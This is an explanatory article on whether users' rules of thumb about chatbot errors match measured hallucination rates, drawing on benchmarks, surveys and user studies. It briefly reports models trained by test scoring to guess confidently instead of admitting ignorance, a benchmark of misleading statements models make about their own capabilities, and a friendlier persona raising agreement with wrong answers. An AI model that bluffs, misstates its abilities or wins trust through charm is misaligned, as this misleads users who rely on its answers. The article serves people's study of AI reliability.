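# Do people's intuitions about which AI claims are risky match measured error rates?

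## What it means for an intuition about errors to be right

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. Their answers read well but are sometimes wrong. Users tend to have rules of thumb about which kinds of answers to trust and which to check. They are wary of answers that cover an obscure subject, contain an exact number, give no source, concern very recent news, or just sound odd. Researchers have measured how often models get various kinds of statements wrong. The rules of thumb can be compared with these measurements, but there are several ways to define both agreement and the error rate.

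In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot why a small harbour town lost its fishing fleet. The answer contains a name (the engineer Harold Venn built the harbour wall), a number (the wall is 412 metres long), a citation (a 2009 article in a journal of maritime history describes its construction), a recent fact (the town council voted last month to repair it) and an explanation (the fleet left in the 1960s because the railway closed). A reader would probably check the number and the citation, since both look easy to get wrong and easy to look up. The explanation is easier to overlook. The fleet may well have left and the railway may well have closed, but the two events could be unrelated.

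A *claim* is a statement in an answer that a reader can check separately. The explanation about the fleet contains three claims: that the fleet left, that the railway closed, and that the closure caused the fleet to leave.

### How a fluent answer comes to be wrong

With web search off, a model writes claims from memory, which means the patterns training left in its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). With search on, software adds text from web pages to the question, and the model uses both that text and its memory. Search helps, but it can return a poor page, and the model can misreport what a page says.

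Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models so easily write false claims in good prose. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from almost any text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. According to their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so developers who tune a model to do well on tests also train it to guess.

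The theoretical paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concludes that different types of fact should have different error rates. If that is right, people's intuitions about which types are riskier can be right or wrong.

These errors are usually called *hallucinations*, meaning claims that a model states as fact although they are false or their source does not support them. Studies define the term differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's text or instructions. Kalai and colleagues treat a wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as a hallucination. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test built on conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, excludes reasoning slips such as 1+1=3. It counts any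 claim whose citation is wrong or whose source does not support it, which could include a true claim.

The word "hallucination" is easily misunderstood outside research papers too. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 listed an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the new model scored 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the surrounding text, the benchmark appears to measure misleading statements a model makes about its own capabilities. The Next Web (2026) described the result simply as a drop in Astra's "hallucination rate". A reader could easily conclude that about 4% of Astra's factual claims are wrong, but the benchmark probably measures something different.

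### Error rate and share of errors

The *error rate* of a type of claim is the fraction of claims of that type that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the type's *share of errors*, which is the fraction of all wrong claims that belong to that type.

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 claims. Ten are numbers, and three of those are wrong. The other 90 are names, events, descriptions and so on, and six of those are wrong. The error rate is 30% for numbers and just under 7% for everything else, so numbers are much riskier than the other claims overall. But they account for only three of the nine errors.

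Both facts have a use. Someone who checks only the numbers makes ten checks and finds three errors; ten checks spread at random over the other claims would turn up fewer than one on average. That is what the error rate is good for. But the number-checker also leaves six errors in place, and no amount of extra care with numbers will get at them. The link between the two quantities is

share of errors = (error rate of the type × fraction of claims that are of the type) ÷ overall error rate

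which here is 0.30 × 0.10 ÷ 0.09, or one third. A rare type of claim can have a dreadful error rate and account for hardly any of the errors. It also follows that a study which collects known mistakes and sorts them by kind yields shares only. To get error rates one also needs to know how many claims of each kind were correct.

### From single claims to whole answers

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 40 claims has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^40).

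Independence is a strong assumption, because errors in real conversations tend to cluster. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in its later replies, presumably because the earlier mistakes are part of the model's input for each new reply. When errors cluster, the same 2% error rate is concentrated in fewer answers, so the chance that an answer contains at least one error falls below 55%. In the extreme case where all 40 claims are right or wrong together, that chance is 2%.

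This is why it matters whether a published error rate is per claim or per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) notes that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response. The two rates can also give different impressions of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each.

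Severity is a further complication. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong with search on, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one *major* wrong claim. Its responses averaged seven or eight claims, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained an error of any size. The gap between 29% and 4.8% could come from errors clustering in the same responses or from OpenAI leaving out minor errors, and the chart does not separate the two.

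### What abstention does to a rate

*Abstention* is when a model declines to answer or responds "I don't know." It affects every error rate, because whoever calculates the rate must decide whether to include unanswered questions in the denominator.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 difficult short-answer questions with web search off, and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, whereas a person reading an answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. The table compares the paper's figures for two of the models it tested with those that Artificial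 Analysis (2026), the benchmarking firm behind the test, gave in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final one leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model, web search off | Correct | Published "hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
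| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (November 2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (September 2026) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

When Haiku gave an answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, although the published rate makes Haiku look three times as trustworthy. Haiku was wrong on fewer than half as many questions because it declined to answer so many. Fable 5.1's answers were wrong less than half as often as GPT-5's, but its published rate is not far below GPT-5's because, on most of the relatively few questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

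A model that never answered would make no errors, but it would also fail to answer questions it should. *Know2Guess* (2026) includes both questions a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. The small open model Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered.

In longer answers, abstention mostly takes the form of leaving things out, and a claim that a model leaves out does not enter a per-claim rate. Researchers therefore use a pair of measures. *Precision* is the fraction of stated claims that are true, so it is one minus the error rate. *Recall* is the fraction of the known facts that the model states. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models in September and October 2026 to list everything they knew about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, from memory alone. GPT-5 Nano reached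 92.8% precision with 8.9% recall. Gemini 3 Flash had 64.0% precision and 34.9% recall, so it covered about four times as much of the known material and was much less reliable claim for claim. (Precision here means that the collected web pages support the claim, and some unsupported claims may be true all the same.)

The same model can move along this scale when its reasoning effort changes. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.6 listed about 11 claims per subject, returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects, and had a precision of 85.3%. At high effort, it listed 23 claims per subject, returned nothing for only 15 subjects, and had a precision of 76.9%. Its error rate on this measure rose from roughly 15% to 23%, which Giordano and Razniewski attribute mainly to a greater willingness to assert things.

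### Three ways for an intuition to match

A rule of thumb can correctly rank types of claim by how often they are wrong. In the example with 100 claims, a reader who trusts numbers less than everything else has the ranking right, which is enough to decide what to check first. Surveys of which answers people distrust can test a ranking, but usually little else.

Getting the level right is harder. Numbers in the example are wrong 30% of the time. A reader who believes the figure is 90% might throw away many good answers, and one who believes it is 1% might never check, yet both could rank numbers as the riskiest type. Such beliefs are also hard to compare with measured rates, because testers often pick hard questions on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's system card, reports error rates on prompts chosen because models are most likely to fail on them, and warns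 that the values do not reflect everyday use. The same goes for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses conversations that users had flagged for errors. Someone who guesses that one in fifty claims in their own chats is wrong could still be right, even if the error rate on such a test is one in five.

An intuition can also be right by picking out the wrong claims within a type. The rule "check the numbers" doesn't distinguish among the ten numbers. A reader who has time to check only three and chooses them at random will find, on average, 0.9 of the three wrong ones. A reader who can sense which numbers are wrong will find more, and this is probably what most people mean when they say they can tell when a chatbot is making things up. Knowing how often numbers are wrong doesn't help with this. Research comparing people's confidence in answers with the model's own looks at two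 gaps: the calibration gap, which bears on the level, and the discrimination gap, which bears on this last ability.

### Why old error rates mislead

People form their rules of thumb over years of use, while the models keep changing. In November 2025 the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39%. On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly without search. This comparison understates the improvement, because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October 2026 that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. OpenAI's August figures show GPT-5.6 Sol making roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of its hard prompt sets. A model's name is also not enough to identify the version tested, since OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for older models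 may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

Results from Fan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that error rates all fall by the same proportion. If they don't, an old ranking of error rates may be out of date as well as the rates themselves. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 44.8% on legal cases, 84.0% on research questions and 85.6% on medical guidelines, so law was by far the safest. With search, the rates were 33.0%, 29.6% and 29.2%, which made law slightly the worst. For GPT-5.2-thinking, law was the safest with or without search. Search lowered its rates on research and medicine to around 50%, while its rate on law stayed near 35%.

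## Which answers people distrust and which they check

Pollsters usually measure trust in chatbots by topic. In an older US poll by KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, 54% of adults trusted chatbots at least a fair amount to give reliable information on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance. The figure was 48% for technology, 29% for health and 19% for politics. People who already used AI trusted chatbots more on all four topics, but only 36% of them trusted chatbots on health and 24% on politics.

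In newer polls, more people who use chatbots for health call the information helpful than trust its accuracy. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey, 47% of these users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that when Gallup asked recent users whether they trusted the accuracy of such information, about a third trusted it, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Both results can be true, because someone can get good questions for their doctor out of an answer without believing all of it.

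In another Pew poll, which Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026, 45% of frequent AI users called the health information they received highly accurate, compared with 13% of people who used AI sometimes or rarely. Experience may build trust, but it is just as possible that people who distrust the answers stop asking. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half never use a chatbot. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. A poll of users therefore leaves out many of the most distrustful people.

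The pattern for news is similar. The *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that a fifth of respondents trusted chatbots' answers, while 37% trusted the news in general. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbots. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who already use chatbots.

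Distrust of AI answers on a topic can have causes other than expected errors, so the KFF figures, with politics at the top, aren't necessarily a ranking of error rates. People may expect political answers to be biased, or worry about health answers because a mistake could hurt them. A topic also includes many types of claim, such as doses, citations and accounts of how a drug works, and you can't tell from a poll about "health" which of these people doubt.

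### What people say makes them check

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do.

There is reason to doubt the 38% figure. Some participants who said they verified everything also admitted relying on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may be unusually careful. They also showed participants an example of a hallucination during the survey, and at least two people lost trust after seeing it. They cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

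A quarter of participants decided whether to check an answer by thinking about what would happen if it were wrong. One trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would be harmless and "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. This participant was adjusting for the harm a mistake would do, which is a reasonable way to decide what to check, because the expected harm from an unchecked claim is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is. The percentages don't make sense as estimates of accuracy, since an answer doesn't become less accurate because more depends on it. Someone who checks whatever matters most isn't judging which claims are likely to be wrong, so error rates can't confirm or refute this approach.

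Other participants decided whether to check an answer by how it sounded. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me," one wrote. Several didn't check simple facts or general knowledge. Among the people who said they had come across hallucinations, 58% had recognised them by the poor quality of the content. That figure is weak evidence of how often errors look bad, because people can only describe the errors they noticed, and a false claim in a well-written answer may go unnoticed.

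In *College Students' Credibility Assessments of GenAI-Generated Information for Academic Tasks*, Choi, Bak and colleagues interviewed 25 US college students between April and June 2023, so the students were describing early versions of ChatGPT. Students typically checked names, quotations, references and code. Some had come across invented references, and one had seen ChatGPT cite people who didn't exist. Students also worried about outdated information. One said that ChatGPT couldn't go beyond 2021, and another wouldn't ask it whether to wear a mask that day. One student saw no reason to check answers about cooking.

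This is not necessarily a list of risky claims, because students may check claims that are easy to test, whatever their error rate. Choi and colleagues found that students were more willing to check when checking was possible, for example by searching for a name or running a piece of code to see whether it works. Explanations are much harder to look up, and some students even counted them in an answer's favour. "I think that's very credible when they try to explain to you why," said one, who had been using ChatGPT to fix code.

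To judge an answer, the students compared it with Google results, asked someone who knew the subject, checked it against the assignment's instructions, or rephrased the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. Some relied on what people on social media thought of ChatGPT. Many compared the answer with what they already knew, which works only on familiar subjects. One student said that for something completely new, they would "of course" go back and verify it.

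Researchers at work did not always do so. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour on a task from their own research. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The academics didn't know in advance that the study was about verification, so their behaviour is more informative than questionnaire answers.

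When the academics asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they tended to check the parts that clashed with their memory of it. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although those summaries needed checking more because the academics couldn't spot errors from memory. Two of them pointed out that unfamiliar subjects carry more risk, but another admitted accepting information that sounded plausible.

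Several features of the text set off checks. One participant became suspicious because a summary didn't use the language of the paper's authors, and another because ChatGPT had merged two items of a list. Bold statements without a reference sent people to the literature. References themselves had mixed effects: a proper academic format reassured some participants, while others remembered "phantom references" from earlier sessions and grew more careful. (Experiments on citations and trust come up again with citations and links.)

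Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a check. Six participants pointed out inaccuracies but let them stand. One of them saw that a summary had confused GPT-4V with GPT-4 and decided that it didn't matter for her purpose. Another looked up a quotation, found that its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph, judged it correct and didn't check the next two. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues didn't observe that later work, so it is unclear how many of these checks took place.

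Such habits depend partly on how people think chatbots work. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups on people's "folk theories" of chatbots, meaning their informal ideas about the technology. People built these theories from terms such as "machine learning", from their own conversations with chatbots and from comparisons with familiar objects, and the theories shaped how they used the tools. The other studies contain examples. The student who said that ChatGPT couldn't go beyond 2021 thought of it as a database, which is a good reason to be wary of it on current events. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants assumed that the information came from "valid Google sources" and saw no need to check it. Each theory fits only some products at some times, because some chatbots search the web and others answer only from what they learned in training.

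### What people do with an answer in front of them

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied real conversations at a much larger scale, using 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections that run up to October 2025 and consist mostly of ChatGPT conversations. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into accepting (carrying on without visible doubt), checking (asking for a source or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction).

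Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 38% who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify, because the logs contain only what people typed into the chat. Someone who confirmed a claim on Google and went on talking counts as accepting it. "Checking" here also means asking the same chatbot that made the claim, which is a weak test.

The wording of an answer was only fairly weakly related to what users did next. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. After strongly confident answers, the challenging ratio was 8% higher and the checking ratio did not clearly change, which fits the academics' suspicion of bold statements, but only weakly. After answers that contained a web address, the checking ratio was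 73% higher and the challenging ratio was 86% higher. People who already want evidence may ask for links, and a link also gives them something to object to, so these increases do not show that links make people suspicious.

Biswas and Lin then tried to predict users' reactions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on features of the answer scored 0.551. Predictions based on the topic and purpose of the opening message, and on how far the conversation had gone, scored 0.592. Neither approach predicted individual reactions well, but the user's purpose mattered somewhat more than the answer's appearance.

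Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the time. Of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in this group, compared with 12.4% for requests for information and 5.2% for writing. Technology was one of the more trusted topics in KFF's poll, and technical conversations probably contain so much dispute because technical errors are easy to notice. When a command fails, the user comes back and complains, however much they trusted it beforehand, whereas no error message alerts them to a wrong date in a history answer.

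The answers in the same logs often seem to give users little information for checking a source. Using software, Biswas and Lin found language that appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. The real gap is probably smaller. A manual check suggested that only about two thirds of the detected appeals were genuine, which would lower 31.9% to roughly 21%. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen, since the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate field for sources.

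According to Press Gazette's account of the Reuters Institute report, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the sources when they get links. This can't be checked against conversation logs, which don't record clicks, but an experiment with a browser extension offers a partial comparison.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 with web search on. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The chatbot supplied links with its answers, and participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were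 ones the chatbot had linked to. People reading news might well click more, since these were trivia questions and a search button sat right beside the chatbot, but 1% is still far below 42%.

Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. Neither the question nor whether the chatbot answered it correctly had a detectable effect on whether participants looked elsewhere, but their trust in chatbots did. For an increase in trust of one standard deviation (roughly the gap between an average participant and a fairly trusting one), the odds of opening an ordinary website fell by more than 90%. Yazan and colleagues describe this as existing trust, but they measured it after the task, so some participants may have reported less trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

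When asked how they had decided, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions, and most mentioned intuition, such as a feeling that the answer sounded wrong. But only 54 varied their use of ordinary websites from question to question. Some of the others may have varied in whether they asked the chatbot a follow-up question or consulted another AI tool. Even so, people seem to describe themselves as more selective than they are. They may also miss some of what influences them. Only seven mentioned the chatbot's friendliness, yet participants given a warm version that used emojis agreed with its wrong answers more often than those given a neutral one.

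The belief that a question was hard for the chatbot did affect behaviour. Participants' odds of opening an ordinary website were about 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty. They were also more likely to reject the chatbot's answers to questions they thought were hard, whether those answers were right or wrong, and did slightly worse overall as a result. Yazan and colleagues had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so a question's difficulty was unrelated to whether the answer was wrong. Outside the experiment, difficulty may be a good predictor of errors, so distrusting answers to hard questions may still be a sensible rule.

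### The rules to compare with error rates

No published study appears to have asked people to rank types of claim by risk and then scored the same model's claims of each type. The comparison therefore has to combine research on what people believe with separate research on what models get wrong, which used different models and often different questions. This also makes it better suited to testing whether people rank the types correctly than whether they estimate the error rates correctly.

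The evidence that people follow each rule is also uneven. Chatbot users are often warned about exact numbers and obscure subjects, but the interviews and surveys described here don't show that users apply either warning as a rule. The closest example for obscure subjects is the student who would verify anything new to him or her. But a subject that is new to the reader may be well covered in a model's training text. Most people know little about the kidney, for example, but much has been written about it. Conversely, someone may know their own village well when a model has almost no information about it.

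| Rule of thumb | Evidence that people follow it |
|---|---|
| Doubt answers to hard questions and leave simple facts unchecked | Documented among users: Yazan and colleagues on hard questions, Ryser and colleagues on simple facts |
| Doubt answers about obscure people, places and works | Mainly advice; users report doubting subjects that are new to them, which is a different rule |
| Check exact numbers and dates | Mainly advice; some students tested answers to maths problems |
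| Check references and quotations, and be wary of claims without a source | Documented among users: Choi and colleagues, Visani Scozzi and colleagues |
| Doubt answers about recent events | Documented among students in 2023: Choi and colleagues |
| Trust an answer more when it explains how or why | Documented among some students: Choi and colleagues |
| Check what sounds odd and accept what sounds right | Documented among users: Ryser and colleagues, Visani Scozzi and colleagues, Yazan and colleagues |

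## Hard questions and easy questions

People who trust a chatbot on easy questions and doubt it on hard ones are assuming that models make more errors on the questions people find hard. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment tended to follow this rule, but the experiment couldn't show whether it works. Testing the rule requires people's difficulty ratings and models' answers for the same questions.

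### Expected difficulty and errors up to GPT-4

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, collected both for 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI, ten from Meta and twelve from the research collaboration BigScience. The strongest was GPT-4, and none could search the web. The researchers built five sets of questions and looked for a feature of each set that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum. They then converted all five features to one scale from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how often an average person would answer incorrectly. A score of 35 means that people expect an average person to get the question wrong 35% of the time.

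| Task set | What makes a question hard | An example and its score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | Unscramble "efe": 18 |
| City geography | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
| Multiple-choice science | People's difficulty ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond: 37 |
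| Rewriting or extracting text | Length of the text and amount of change | Find the domain in an email address: 39 |

The scale measures how hard people think a question is for a person, which may differ from how hard they think it is for a chatbot. (The city questions also treat obscurity as difficulty, and obscure places come up again in the next section.)

Zhou and colleagues put each question to the models in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and other replies that don't answer the question). Every model got fewer questions right as expected difficulty rose, and the correlation was strong in every task set, except for the BigScience models on addition. So people rank questions well within a type of task. For example, they are right to expect that a 16-letter anagram is riskier than a three-letter one. But an anagram and a science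 question with the same difficulty score may not be equally risky.

The models also made mistakes on easy questions. None of Meta's models reached 60% correct even on the easiest ones. Science was the only safe area, with GPT-4 almost perfect on easy and medium questions. In other areas, errors became rarer as questions got easier but never disappeared. The rule would work best with a model that is right on everything up to some level of difficulty and wrong on everything above it, because users could learn where that level is. Larger and more heavily tuned models came no closer to this pattern. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. The researchers describe how baffling it is for a user to see a model add 50-digit numbers and then fail to add 3913 and 92.

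Models declined to answer hard questions only slightly more often than easy ones, so abstention didn't warn users of likely errors either. The earliest models often produced text that couldn't be read as an answer. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, but many questions that earlier models had failed to answer now got plausible wrong answers.

In a second study, people marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, even on questions that people recognise as hard, so knowing that a question is hard did not make them suspicious enough of the answer. This mistake was rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check the result against the question. Most participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably have caught more of the chemistry errors.

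### Easy questions for current models

In November 2026, a Google team tested whether newer models are safe on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks without web search or other tools. In one task, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that aren't steaming. The tasks come in 136 families of four, and the versions in a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model tried every task six times. The researchers used these attempts to calculate how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each.

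| Model, highest effort tested, no web search | Right on a single try | Whole family right, all 16 tries | Same, maths and symbol tasks | Same, vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

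Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed it, so these error rates are for known weak spots, not everyday easy questions. The tasks also aren't quite as trivial for people as they sound. Four people, without calculators or other aids, tried one version from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. That figure is inflated because the researchers had already dropped the tasks that fewer than three of the four people solved. Even so, the twelve best models all scored higher than 90.8% on a single try.

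The 2024 finding that easy questions aren't completely safe still holds, since even the best model failed about one try in 45. The finding that progress happens mainly on hard questions looks out of date, because the failure rate on these easy tasks fell from 14.3% to 6.6% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Neither model was on the panel used to choose the tasks, so the selection shouldn't favour one over the other. The finding that newer models rarely abstain no longer holds for all of them, as Claude 4.5 Haiku's results on AA-Omniscience showed.

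People's sense of difficulty now misleads them most on tasks with pictures. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting overlapping objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. People found such tasks the easiest. On the full set of 315 candidate tasks, they got 84% of the vision tasks right but only 76% of the maths and symbol tasks. The models showed the opposite pattern on the tasks that made the final set, getting 98% right on maths and symbols and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models.

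That reversal may partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. A sum or logic puzzle probably has to be fiddly to make a 2026 model fail, and fiddly puzzles are hard for people too. But a model can fail on a picture that people find easy, such as one of keys bunched on a ring. So the result doesn't overturn the 2024 finding that, among sums or among anagrams, the ones people expect to be harder are riskier. It does show that a model's answer about an image isn't reliable just because a child could answer the question.

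Some text questions also look easier than they are. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. A reader who half-remembers the puzzle may make the same mistake and miss the model's error.

How long a model reasons also affects its error rate. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, the share of maths and symbol families it got entirely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision results barely changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate on a single try rose from 2.2% to 5.1% at low effort. Someone who switches to a faster mode because a question looks simple may lose some of the reliability that made simple questions seem safe.

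### How predictable errors are

A question can be hard because it needs specialist knowledge, because it takes many steps, or because the relevant detail is buried in a long text, though people usually speak of difficulty as a single quantity. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict errors from these separate demands in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in Nature in 2026). They wrote 18 scales, most of them for kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and described what a question at each level from 0 to 5 looks like. They added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, which is low for multiple-choice questions. The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

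For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from the ratings alone whether the model would answer a question correctly. To score such a program, take one question the model got right and one it got wrong, and see how often the program gives the first a better chance of success. Guessing would score 50%. On average the program scored 84% on tasks like those it had trained on, 81% on new tasks and 75% on questions from entirely new tests. (The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.)

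The predicted chances were also close to the actual rates of correct answers. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, the program predicted at least a 90% chance of a correct answer on 55% of the questions. A tool like this could therefore identify a large set of questions on which errors are uncommon but still occur.

These results suggest that much of a question's risk can be judged from the question alone, but not from any single kind of difficulty. The score on familiar tasks was 81% with only the six most useful ratings, which include logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics. It was 74% with only three ratings that have little to do with knowledge or reasoning: how unusual the question is, how much work it takes and how guessable the answer is.

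People don't seem to use this information well. In the supplement to the published paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people's predictions of whether GPT-4 would succeed were only slightly better than chance. People's ratings of difficulty did track errors in the 2024 result, but those ratings covered the whole range from three-letter anagrams to 100-digit sums, where even a rough sense of difficulty works. It is harder to tell which of several similar questions a model will miss.

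The ratings can't do that either. Two wordings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, yet a model may answer one correctly and the other wrongly. Humanity's First Exam tested 18 models on four versions of a spatial puzzle. Fifteen of them failed one version, which accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. The researchers had checked that all four versions used the same logic and were unambiguous. Something about that version is hard for models in general, but someone reading all four would have little reason to single it out. The program's results also come from models no newer than early 2025, and its accuracy on new tests dropped most for reasoning models, which are now the leading kind.

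### "It got that right, so it will get this right"

People also use what they have seen a model do to judge whether it can answer a new question. Someone who sees it solve a physics problem might go from 60% to 75% sure that it can solve an algebra problem. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the *human generalization function*. It describes how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after they see its answer to a different question.

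Generalizing in this way can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first learns that it is good only for arithmetic, uses it for that and gets no wrong answers. A user who tries the second sees it solve an advanced problem, decides that it is good at mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the user asks equally many of each, a third of the answers are wrong.

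To see how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 such updates on pairs of questions from 79 tasks, from law and economics to logic puzzles. They didn't tell participants which model they were judging. For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing the answer to one question didn't change people's minds about the other, so the researchers used an algorithm to find more pairs where it did. They also trained a program to predict these changes. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would not improve someone's opinion of its chemistry, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change their opinion.

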